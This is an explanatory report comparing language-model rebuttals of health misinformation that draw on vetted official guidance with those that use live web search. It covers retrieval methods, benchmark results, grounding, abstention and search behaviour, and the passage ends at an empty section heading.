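# Countering health misinformation with language models: vetted guidance versus live web search

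## Health misinformation, rebuttals and retrieved evidence

Health misinformation is health information that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time. A rebuttal is a reply that corrects it, such as a comment under a post, a fact-checker's short verdict, or a chatbot's answer to someone who asks whether a rumour is true. Large language models, the programs that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a rebuttal in seconds. Developers have two main ways to base the rebuttal on outside evidence. They can give the model a fixed set of documents that people have chosen and checked, such as official public-health guidance, or connect it to a web search that runs when the question is asked. Some systems do both.

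Many people already ask chatbots about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including working out the cause of symptoms and understanding lab results. The share was 44% among people under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide send ChatGPT a prompt about healthcare every day. These figures do not measure how many of the questions involve a false claim, since someone asking about a blood test may not be responding to a rumour.

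### What counts as misinformation

The fullest definition of misinformation about science comes from *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It defines the term as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The words "at the time" matter because scientific consensus can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, and it later shifted to spread through the air. For some months it was also uncertain whether the drug hydroxychloroquine was a useful treatment, until further studies showed that it did not work. A rebuttal that repeats an outdated consensus can therefore become misinformation itself.

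The committee left intent out of its definition. A sharer's intent is very hard to establish once many people have passed a claim on. False information from someone who knows it is false is usually called disinformation. The distinction makes little difference to the wording of a single rebuttal, because a liar and an honest believer call for the same evidence. It matters more for the evidence itself, because someone who wants to deceive can publish pages for a search engine to find.

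The US health department's *Surgeon General's Advisory on Building a Healthy Information Environment* gives a shorter definition, covering information that is "false, inaccurate, or misleading". Misleading claims are harder to rebut because they can be true. For example, a true count of people who fell ill after a vaccination misleads readers if it leaves out how many fell ill without one, and a reply that merely calls the count false would be wrong.

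Somebody also has to decide what the evidence shows. *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 research papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that most relied on scientific evidence or on guidelines from reputable institutions. One of the 60 counted as vaccine misinformation anything that appeared to contradict the childhood recommendations of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics. That rule gives a clear answer only while the two bodies agree. Another paper classed parents' view that a vaccine was "not needed" as vaccine misinformation, although no test could show such an opinion to be false. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, uses a narrower definition that separates claims that evidence has directly disproved from scientific uncertainty and legitimate disagreement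 among experts. An automated system also needs a distinction of this kind, or it will "correct" people who have said nothing false.

### Who would use an automated rebuttal

Researchers usually call a rebuttal counterspeech, a word they also use for replies to hate speech. They discuss four kinds of user, whose needs differ somewhat.

Health agencies and social media platforms can both use language models to respond to health misinformation. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic to give guidance and counter misinformation. An agency is publicly accountable for everything it publishes, so it has strong reason to want replies that match its own advice. On the social media platform X, the chatbot Grok replies publicly to users who ask about a post,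 and DeVerna and colleagues point out that people who didn't ask also see the replies. These posts may be only hours old, and official guidance may not cover their subject.

The European code for independent fact-checking organisations, as summarised in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026), calls for verifiable facts, clear citation, a preference for primary sources, and precise, non-partisan, unemotional language. In the study, a model wrote a draft from a fact-checking article, and a professional revised it, checking the draft against the article and marking the passages that supported it.

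Ordinary users who reply to a post by a stranger or relative have no such backing. Anik, Song and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* for these users. They argue that users can respond faster than official channels but often struggle to find reliable evidence amid the volume and complexity of what circulates. Tone matters as well as content. According to *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025), earlier researchers had trained generators for factual correctness, politeness and the kind of conversation that follows a reply.

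### Why a model's memory is not enough

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, and training stores what it learns in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Model memory is what the model can state from its parameters alone, without fetching any document. It covers a great deal of medicine but has two weaknesses that directly affect rebuttals.

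One problem is hallucination, which DeVerna and colleagues define as fluent, confident output that is factually incorrect or fabricated. The model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, and a likely sentence about a vaccine trial looks much the same whether or not the trial took place. The basic process does not check the sentence against a record. The prose is just as smooth when the content is wrong, so readers can't detect the error from the writing style.

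The other weakness is that a model's information can be out of date. Training stops at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and the parameters then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Most health advice is fairly stable, but a model that has missed a revision will output the old recommendation in the same confident wording as settled facts.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems by fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. Replacing a document is far easier than retraining a model. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, which answers questions using 687 UK government documents on public health.

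Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, because a whole manual would bury the one relevant paragraph. Feldman and colleagues split their documents at the headings, which gave 5,358 passages. They attached to each passage the headings above it, so a paragraph on dosage can still carry the name of the vaccine it concerns.

The system turns each claim into a query. The simplest method is to use the words of the post unchanged, as Anik and colleagues do for their web search. Because posts contain jokes, insults and several claims at once, a developer may instead have a model rewrite the post as a plain question. A query that uses the wording of a false claim can also return pages that repeat the claim.

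The system then ranks the passages, and there are two common ways to do it. Keyword ranking scores a passage by the terms it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare terms. It is good at exact names such as "H5N1", but a post about "bird flu" shares no words with a passage on "avian influenza". Ranking by meaning handles that case. A second, smaller model converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together when the texts mean similar things. This method can in turn blur two virus strains whose descriptions are nearly alike. Hybrid retrieval runs both and merges the two rankings with a simple formula. (The term refers only to the ranking methods, and has nothing to do with mixing official guidance and web pages.)

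The model receives a prompt containing the claim, the best passages and an instruction to use them. Feldman and colleagues tried between one and 15 passages at a time. Too few may leave out the answer, while too many make the model find it among text that is only nearly relevant. If each passage has an identifier, the model can cite it in its reply. But the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the reply, so the cited passage may not support the sentence.

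### One claim, two sources of evidence

As an example of knowledge that changes, Anik and colleagues cite the US health department's announcement that it would produce 4.8 million doses of H5N1 bird flu vaccine in case of a pandemic. Suppose someone posts the next day, "There is no bird flu vaccine and nobody is making one."

The first system uses a vetted collection, a fixed set of documents that people have chosen and checked. Research papers often call its contents static evidence. Staff at a health agency assembled this collection some months ago from pages by WHO and the US National Institutes of Health, and the software split the pages into passages the same day. The system uses the post as a query. Keyword ranking favours passages containing "flu" and "vaccine", most of which concern the seasonal jab, while ranking by meaning brings up a page on avian influenza. The model receives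 sound material on how the virus spreads and perhaps on how countries prepare vaccines for a pandemic, but nothing about the 4.8 million doses, because no document in the collection mentions them. A careful reply would correct what it could and state that the evidence doesn't cover the doses. Otherwise, the model might fill the gap from model memory without the reader noticing.

Given the same post, a system with live search searches the web when the question is asked. The papers call the results dynamic evidence. The system sends the query to a commercial search engine, which ranks pages from its own index of the web. The system then downloads the top results and extracts passages from them, and the remaining steps are as before. (More elaborate systems let the model read the results and search again.) This time the prompt may well include news reports of the announcement, so the reply can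 give the number of doses and link to a source. The results might also include a shop that sells "immune boosters", a blog that makes the poster's claim at greater length, and a years-old article that was correct when published. The basic steps don't mark which sources are reliable or current.

The two systems can use the same model, prompt and ranking method and still differ in who controls the evidence. Identifiable people chose every document in the vetted collection before the post existed. Only they can add or remove one, so an outsider who wants to alter the answer has to persuade them or get the official guidance changed. In live search, the documents are whatever a search company's ranking returned seconds before the reply. Anyone able to publish a web page can try to get it into the results, and a page's owner can rewrite it between one question and the next. After a complaint, the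 agency can find the passage at fault in its collection, but the live results may be gone unless the system kept a copy.

### Accuracy, recency, grounding and consistency

People who compare these systems often use "reliability" to mean one of four different qualities. Two of these are accuracy, which is whether the reply is true, and recency, which is whether it takes account of the latest evidence and advice. A text can easily have one without the other. For example, a decades-old statement that lead in drinking water is harmful is still accurate, while a page published this morning may be false.

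Grounding is the degree to which a cited source supports a statement. A reply that repeats a false claim from the web page it cites is well grounded but inaccurate. A reply can also be true but poorly grounded if the page it cites doesn't address the claim, so readers who follow the link can't confirm it.

Research papers do not always distinguish factual accuracy from grounding in their labels. Anik and colleagues report a score for "factual accuracy", but they obtain it by having a language model compare the reply with the evidence that the system gathered, so it comes close to measuring grounding. Feldman and colleagues separate "faithfulness", which forbids any claim absent from the official passage, from "factual consistency", which requires the parts that draw on the passage to convey it correctly. A reply with one true but unsupported sentence would fail on faithfulness but could pass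 on factual consistency. Both criteria take the guidance as the standard, so neither would detect an error in it.

Consistency can also mean giving the same answer when the same question is asked repeatedly. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change even when the evidence does not. Live search adds further variation because the search results change too. DeVerna and colleagues describe a related problem, that the quality of answers varies between models and with the phrasing of a question. They also recount the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation and concluded that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. Asking it again could not have settled this, because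 the answer might have been different. Consistency does not prove accuracy, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Three positions

Feldman and colleagues are among those who favour vetted guidance. They want answers to rest on official documents that an institution explicitly maintains, because even small errors in public-health advice can do harm across a population. The argument for live search is that rumours and recommendations change faster than anyone can revise a collection of documents, so a rebuttal needs to draw on sources published right up to the time of the question. Anik and colleagues argue for using both, with established guidance to help filter out poor web pages and live search to find the latest developments.

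## The case for a vetted collection of health guidance

People who favour a vetted collection mostly argue that a health agency is responsible for the rebuttals it publishes and needs to be able to say where a sentence came from. Official guidance makes that fairly easy, because each document has a known author, a date and often a version number. If a reply is wrong, staff can work out whether the guidance, the retrieval or the model's wording was at fault. They can then correct the document, and later replies will draw on the corrected text. Feldman and colleagues consider this important for agencies that revise their advice during an outbreak.

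With a fixed collection, the same query run with the same software also retrieves the same passages each time, so a tester can repeat an experiment and an auditor can reconstruct an old reply. The model may still word its answer differently. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, think traceability will outlast the other benefits, because any gain in accuracy from retrieval may shrink as models improve, but readers will still want to trace a recommendation to a particular version of a guideline.

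Feldman and colleagues add that an agency can keep the model and the documents on its own computers, which matters when people type in details of their health. It can also use a small model that anyone may download, if retrieval makes up for what the model doesn't know.

Vetted guidance can still be wrong. It goes out of date, and people sometimes dispute official sources with good reason. The argument is that a named body is responsible for correcting such faults. Experiments are needed to find out whether using the guidance also makes replies more accurate.

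### An early system for COVID-19 rebuttals

*Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, called RARG. Its collection held the titles and abstracts of 1,118,112 academic articles on COVID-19. For each false claim, RARG used keyword ranking to pick 20 candidate articles, and a second model ranked them by relevance. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then wrote a reply from the top few. The researchers had trained it first on example replies and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that refuted the claim, stated facts, stayed polite and used the evidence.

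On the main set of vaccine claims, RARG scored 0.965 out of 1 for refutation, against 0.857 for GPT-3.5. Retrieval alone added little. Llama 2 without the special training scored 0.727 from memory and 0.761 with retrieved abstracts. Yue and colleagues suspect that the untrained models often mistook false posts for true ones and replied accordingly. Giving such a model better documents doesn't necessarily make it refute a false post.

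The scoring was automatic, with no human evaluation. The ranking model that scored relevance to the claim and to the evidence had also supplied part of the training reward, so the training had directly targeted those scores. RARG is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since replaced Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

### Finding the right passage in UK guidance

The largest test of official guidance is a study Feldman and colleagues published in July 2026. It uses PubHealthBench, a set of 7,929 multiple-choice questions about the 687 UK government documents (5,358 passages) described earlier.

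The questions come from *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at the UK Health Security Agency. The team selected passages containing a public-health recommendation and had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write two questions about each. Every question had one correct option and six wrong ones. A model then filtered out questions that seemed faulty, and experts checked a random sample of 800. Because each question came from a single passage, the researchers know which passage the retrieval software should find.

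Feldman and colleagues tested eight embedding models, which rank passages by meaning, and two keyword-ranking methods. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, ranked the right passage in the top ten for 98% of questions (a measure called recall at ten) and first for 76%. BM25, a standard keyword method, reached 91% and 65%, better than some of the embedding models. For example, the small model EmbeddingGemma ranked the right passage in the top ten for only 69% of questions.

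Hybrid retrieval improved the results for every embedding model. Ranking by meaning and ranking by keywords produce scores on different scales, so adding the scores together would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's place in the two lists:

score = α / (c + m) + (1 − α) / (c + k)

Here *m* is the passage's rank by meaning and *k* is its rank by keyword. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ranking by meaning counts. The constant *c* reduces the advantage of being at the very top of one list. Feldman and colleagues set it at 60, a value from the original work on the method.

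Suppose the query is the post claiming that nobody is making a bird flu vaccine. Passage A, a general page on avian influenza, comes 1st by meaning but 40th by keywords. Passage B, on preparing vaccines for a pandemic, comes 3rd by meaning and 2nd by keywords. With α at 0.75, the best setting for NV-Embed-v2, the scores are:

- Passage A: 0.75 / 61 + 0.25 / 100 = 0.0123 + 0.0025 = 0.0148
- Passage B: 0.75 / 63 + 0.25 / 62 = 0.0119 + 0.0040 = 0.0159

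Passage B wins because it ranks well in both lists. With *c* at 60, coming first by meaning is worth only about 3% more than coming third. If *c* were zero, first place would be worth three times as much as third, and passage A would win easily. Passage A also wins, by 0.0161 to 0.0159, when the weight α is 0.95, because the keyword ranking then hardly counts.

With this method, NV-Embed-v2 found the right passage in the top ten for 99% of questions and ranked it first for 80%. Smaller models gained more. ModernBERT-base, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, went from ranking the right passage first for 63% of questions to 74%, and almost matched NV-Embed-v2 on the top ten. An agency with modest computers could therefore get most of the benefit. The gains may be slightly overstated, though, because the researchers chose the best α for each model on the same questions they used to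 measure the results.

The software was also much less likely to put the right passage near the top when that passage was longer than 700 or 800 words. Long passages tend to cover several subjects, so their embeddings are less distinctive. Dividing a manual well may be as useful to an agency as buying a larger model.

### What the models did with the passages

The two PubHealthBench studies used the same 7,929 questions, so their results are comparable. The figures with retrieval are each model's best result across several settings.

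| Model | From memory (Harris and colleagues, 2025) | With retrieval (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Retrieval cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from one in five to about one in fifty. This put it ahead of GPT-4.5, a much larger model that scored 92.5% without retrieval. It also beat a comparison group of five people without specialist training, who scored 88% using search engines for about two minutes per question. Only the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, stayed below the human score with retrieval. Most models did best with three to five retrieved passages, and additional passages mainly added distraction.

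In the expert check, about 5.5% of questions were ambiguous or invalid, usually because one of the "wrong" options was as good as the official answer. Harris and colleagues therefore estimated that even an ideal model would score about 97%. Yet eight of the eleven models in the later study scored 97.9% or more, probably because the retrieved passage showed them which of two defensible options the question's author had in mind. This would raise their scores without making their answers more accurate.

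The multiple-choice format also helps models. When they received only one passage, it was the right one for at most 80% of questions, yet accuracy stayed high. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a related passage sometimes contains a valid answer, or can be enough to rule out the wrong options. Someone writing a rebuttal can't use elimination this way because there are no options to choose from.

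The researchers also tested free-form answers, using 760 questions with the options removed and up to 15 passages in the prompt. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer as passing or failing on four criteria. Medium and large models passed on completeness and clarity roughly 88% to 97% of the time. Pass rates were lower for faithfulness, which requires answers to add nothing to the official passage, and even the best model passed only 64% of the time. The models tended to include advice from the other retrieved passages, especially when the right one was low on the list.

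That failure is less serious than making up information. The judge had only the passage the question came from, so it would fail a sentence even if another official document supported it. Still, extra advice can confuse people. Someone who asks whether a vaccine contains a certain ingredient doesn't need storage instructions.

In the 2025 study, no model scored above 75% on free-form answers from memory. The two sets of results cannot be used to measure the effect of adding vetted guidance, because the researchers used different judges and criteria.

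To check the judge, Feldman and colleagues had two experts also mark 100 of the free-form answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
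| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed with each expert on faithfulness at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement was close to chance on factual consistency, which is whether an answer conveys the guidance correctly, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other on this criterion. The automatic scores for factual consistency are therefore of little use, although it matters most for health advice.

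### Rumours about COVID-19

PubHealthBench's exam questions about guidance rarely resemble the rumours people spread. In *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label actual claims as true or false. Their collection held the abstracts of 126,984 peer-reviewed papers from January 2020 to January 2024.

The researchers used two sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. One set came from social media and news outlets and included the claim that chewing raw onions can prevent COVID-19. GPT-4 wrote the other from the papers in the collection.

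GPT-4 labeled 85.6% of the real claims correctly from memory and 94.6% with basic retrieval, which cut the number of wrong labels from about 72 to 27. Two more elaborate systems did better by also having GPT-4 check whether the retrieved abstracts were relevant. If they were not, self-RAG reworded the claim and searched the papers again, and it reached 97.3%. Corrective RAG, which could replace poor results with pages from a web search, reached 97.2%, so access to the web made practically no difference for these claims.

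On the claims that GPT-4 had generated, the gain was much smaller, from 96.0% to at most 97.8%. The collection certainly contained the answers to these claims, but GPT-4 already got nearly all of them right without it, which left little room for improvement. The result on real claims is more useful because nobody had written those claims from the papers.

This evidence does not cover new rumours. Claims about onions, bleach and hydroxychloroquine circulated early in the pandemic, and the collection included research up to the start of 2024, so scientists had had years to study the subject. The task also required only a true-or-false label and a short explanation, and the explanations could be badly wrong. In one example that Li and colleagues printed, corrective RAG labelled as true the false claim that scientists had confirmed direct transmission from pangolins to humans, then discussed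 the chance of another wave of infections.

### A paired test on a German cancer guideline

Vollmer and colleagues used a much smaller collection, the 156-page German guideline on oral cancer, developed by 24 medical societies and organisations. Specialists wrote 50 questions covering the guideline, from risk factors to follow-up care, and five models answered them with and without retrieval. The study compared each model with itself, so differences in general ability between models could not explain the result.

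The software combined the rankings from searches by meaning and by keyword using reciprocal rank fusion, again with a constant of 60. Another model reordered the top 20 passages, and the answering model received the best five. In 92% of cases, these five included the part of the guideline needed to answer the question.

The judge in this study was Claude Sonnet 5, which had no information on which model had written an answer or whether it had used the guideline. It flagged hallucinations in 42% of answers from memory and 4% of answers with retrieval. All five models improved on this measure:

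- GPT-5 fell from 28% to 4%
- DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 26% to 2%
- Mistral Small 3.2 fell from 36% to 4%
- GPT-OSS-120B fell from 58% to 6%
- Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 64% to 4%

Average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.80. The weaker models gained most. Mistral's score rose from 3.40 to 4.34, while GPT-5's rose only from 4.18 to 4.48, a difference that chance could explain. The average answer also shrank from 484 words to 264, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

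Three surgeons also rated the answers, and their ratings showed a similar gain in accuracy. The researchers had removed the citations so that the surgeons wouldn't know which answers had used the guideline, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues accept that expectations may have influenced the ratings. Because they had checked Claude's scores against those of the same surgeons, close agreement between the two can't rule out a shared bias.

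For that reason, they give most weight to measures computed from the retrieval logs, such as the share of answers with a citation that matched a retrieved passage. That share rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. A model given no passages could only score 0%, so the rise is evidence that readers can check the answers, but little evidence that the answers are true.

The measured hallucination rates depend heavily on who judges the answers. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, and in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline attached. Vollmer and colleagues do not consider the two rounds comparable. The drop from 42% to 4% is large, and it recurred on 25 further questions and on a second guideline, but all of these results relied on the same judge and definition. That definition counts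 a contradiction of the reference answer as a hallucination, and the reference answers came from the guideline.

### When the query is a hostile post

The retrieval scores so far, all above 90% for the best systems, come from questions in tidy professional language. In *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) used material closer to an online argument. They studied misinformation mixed with hatred of groups such as migrants, Muslims and women, and did not focus on health. They worked with 23 fact-checkers and staff of campaigning organisations to produce 2,015 fictional dialogues in five languages. In each, a person spreads a hostile falsehood and an expert replies, using fact-checking articles and sometimes a report that counters stereotypes. The experts marked the passages that supported each reply.

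Finding those passages was much harder than in PubHealthBench, even though the collection almost always contained the answer. When the software used a hostile message alone as its query, the best embedding model ranked a relevant passage in its top ten for 46% of messages. Adding the earlier conversation to the query raised this to about 60%, since later messages often refer back to something without naming it.

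Bonaldi and colleagues then had Qwen3 8B, a small model, write replies with no evidence, with the top five passages from the best retriever, or with the passages the experts had chosen. GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the expert-chosen passages. The averages were 2.70 with no evidence, 3.14 with retrieved passages and 4.12 with expert-chosen passages. Retrieved passages therefore raised the average score less than a third as much as expert-chosen ones did.

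The replies followed the passages that the software retrieved, scoring 4.50 for faithfulness to that text. The weak step was choosing the evidence, which a person had done better than the software. Relevance to the hostile message fell slightly, from 4.71 to about 4.5, when the model had evidence to incorporate.

These results also call for some caution, because the measure compares each reply with one particular set of passages and would mark down a different but sound argument. The model was also small, and the scoring was automatic. Even so, someone planning a health system would do better to expect retrieval scores closer to these when people paste in angry posts.

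### Curated fact-checks against web search

All the tests above compare a collection with a model's memory, but in practice the alternative is usually web search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a collection with web search, using political claims from the archive of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation.

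The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles to form the collection. Fifteen models then rated about 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In the main comparison, each model worked from memory or with the six summaries most similar to the claim, and some could also search the web. The scores below are macro F1, where 1 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of claims deserving that label that it finds. Macro F1 is the average across the six labels.

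| Model | Memory only | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The curated summaries beat web search for all three models. Search tripled GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered Gemini's, and Gemini included a web link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and search tools have changed since, so the size of the summaries' advantage is probably out of date.

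The comparison was also uneven. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim, and the researchers marked the models against that verdict. The matching summary was among the top three for 96% of claims, so a model could score well by recognising the right summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence.

Web search could find the same answers, but less reliably. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its replies. The study is good evidence that a well-organised archive delivers an existing fact-check more reliably than those search tools did. It is much weaker evidence about claims that nobody has checked, and DeVerna and colleagues note that they did not test breaking news.

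### The answer-key problem

PolitiFact's verdicts are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that the collection being searched already contained the answers to the test questions. Llama wrote the PubHealthBench questions from the guidance that the models later searched. The German specialists also drew their questions from the guideline, and 17 of the 50 were about details such as the official strength of a recommendation, which a model could hardly work out from general medical knowledge.

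Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsurprising for a model given the right guideline to score higher on questions about it. Their test and the others are still useful because they show whether the software can find a passage that exists and whether the model uses it correctly. An agency can use such tests to compare ranking methods or passage lengths, and can discover that a cheap model is good enough. If a system does badly even when the answer is in its collection, there is little point in pursuing it.

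What such tests leave out is how often the collection has an answer at all. Suppose that it covers a share *p* of the false claims people actually post. If the system is right with probability *a* on covered claims and *b* on the rest, then its overall accuracy is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

A test with an answer key measures *a*, the system's accuracy on claims the guidance covers, and sets *p*, the share of claims covered, at 1. A system might have an *a* of 0.99, about the level in PubHealthBench. If the guidance covered 60% of claims and the system were right on half of the others (both figures are invented), overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 79%. None of the studies above measures *p* for new health rumours.

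A vetted collection can address a rumour without containing a document on that exact rumour. Guidance that no food prevents COVID-19 would answer claims about onions, garlic and whatever food people recommend next. That may be part of why retrieval helped so much with the real claims in Li and colleagues' test. But general guidance can't settle a specific new claim, such as that regulators withdrew a certain batch of vaccine yesterday.

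The wording of questions is another problem. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares machine-written questions with real questions from students, and concludes that a good machine-written set tests coverage but does not represent real use. Hybrid retrieval had no practical benefit for short, real questions and made the system slower. Many social media posts are also short, so the gains from hybrid retrieval in PubHealthBench might not carry over to them.

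A model may also be able to answer from memory. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) points out that it is hard to measure what retrieval adds if a test does not separate it from model memory. The PubHealthBench and German studies handle this fairly well by also reporting results without retrieval. Memory will probably be of little help with a rumour that appeared this morning.

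### Claims that no document addresses

A safe reply tells the user when the collection doesn't cover their question, which researchers call abstention. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) treats abstention as a requirement for medical systems, including for medical questions outside the collection. One of its examples of a mistake to avoid is applying guidance on diabetes in pregnancy to someone who isn't pregnant. The proposed method scores how well each question fits what the system covers, and the system declines to answer if the fit is poor.

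Without such a safeguard, a model can treat the lack of a document as proof that something did not happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example from finance in which a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents did not mention it, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. In the bird flu case, if the collection did not mention the 4.8 million doses, the same mistake could lead a model to reply that no vaccine is in production, which is what the false post claims.

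The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "Not enough information", but the models used this label poorly and often gave a verdict when the matching summary was missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that three small models abstained reliably on general-knowledge questions when the evidence was missing. The results may differ because DeVerna and colleagues' models still had several summaries of similar claims, each with a confident verdict. A health collection would often create the same situation, for example by returning a sound passage on seasonal flu for a question about bird flu.

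Real questions can also rest on an unstated false belief. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, each answered by a clinician who corrected an assumption before giving advice. In an illustrative case, a 67-year-old woman on insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs someone to examine the foot urgently. GPT-5 warned her about infection and then explained how to take the splinter out. A vetted collection might well contain accurate instructions for removing splinters, and a search using her question would probably find them. The reply could then encourage her to do the wrong thing even though every sentence in it had official support.

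PubHealthBench would make it easy to test how models respond when the collection lacks the evidence they need. The researchers know which passage each question came from, so they could delete it, along with any others that give the same answer, and count how often the models respond that the guidance doesn't cover the question. A second test could use only rumours that appeared after the collection was last updated. Even a perfect result on the first test wouldn't show that the models can counter these rumours, because replying that the guidance doesn't cover a rumour is honest but doesn't refute it.

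## The case for searching the live web

Supporters of live search point to the rumours that official guidance doesn't cover. Anyone can make up a health claim in a minute, but an agency has to notice the claim, check the evidence, agree on the wording and publish. Even a fast agency won't write a page about every false local story. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026), a study of Nigerian health claims, cites a fact-check of one such story, that tiger nut drinks had caused a cholera outbreak in Lagos. A general fact sheet on cholera can explain how the disease spreads but is unlikely to mention tiger nuts. A web search could find the article Africa Check had published on this claim.

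Vetted collections also cover few subjects. The set of 687 UK documents that Feldman and colleagues used is large for a vetted collection, but it deals with public health in one country. People also post about supplements, cosmetic procedures and celebrities' illnesses. Many posts refer to something specific, such as a study or an event. If someone writes that "a new Danish study" links a vaccine to asthma, a good reply names the study and explains what it measured, which a general page on vaccine safety can't do.

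### How a model searches and reads

The simplest kind of live search, such as the one in Anik and colleagues' system, uses the whole post as a single query. If the post rambles or leaves out a name, the system can't try a better query.

Newer systems let the model direct the search. Take an invented post: "My cousin's hospital stopped all flu jabs on Monday because a new study found they cause strokes." A model with a search tool might deal with it like this:

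1. The model splits the post into a claim about a study and a claim about a hospital. It writes a short query for the first, such as "flu vaccine stroke risk new study".
2. The search engine returns titles, addresses and snippets, which are extracts of a sentence or two. The model chooses pages to open, and software downloads their text.
3. The model picks out the passages that bear on the claim. Suppose a news article names the journal but doesn't give the size of the risk.
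4. The model judges that this is not enough, searches for the title of the study and finds its abstract.
5. It repeats the process for the hospital and finds a notice that the clinic had moved to Wednesday because of a late delivery.
6. It writes the reply, with links to the abstract and the notice.

Live web search depends on the model's judgement at almost every step, including whether to search at all. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on dated financial facts. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still claimed to know the answers for facts from the next seven quarters. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, this gap was only about one quarter. A model that overestimates its knowledge as badly as Llama did will skip searches it needs, so a developer may do better to require a search for any claim about a recent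 event.

The model also has to decide whether to open a page. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built on fresh news, every model searched more often than it opened full pages, which suggests that the models took what they could from the search snippets. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes the same habit in a test that includes changes to US drug labels, and warns that a misleading snippet can end up in an answer without the model opening the page.

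Accuracy also depends on the search software used with the model. *LiveNewsBench* compared its own search software with the search services that the models' developers sell. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower with Anthropic's. Results for live search therefore apply only to the combination of model and tools tested.

### Web retrieval agents in 2024

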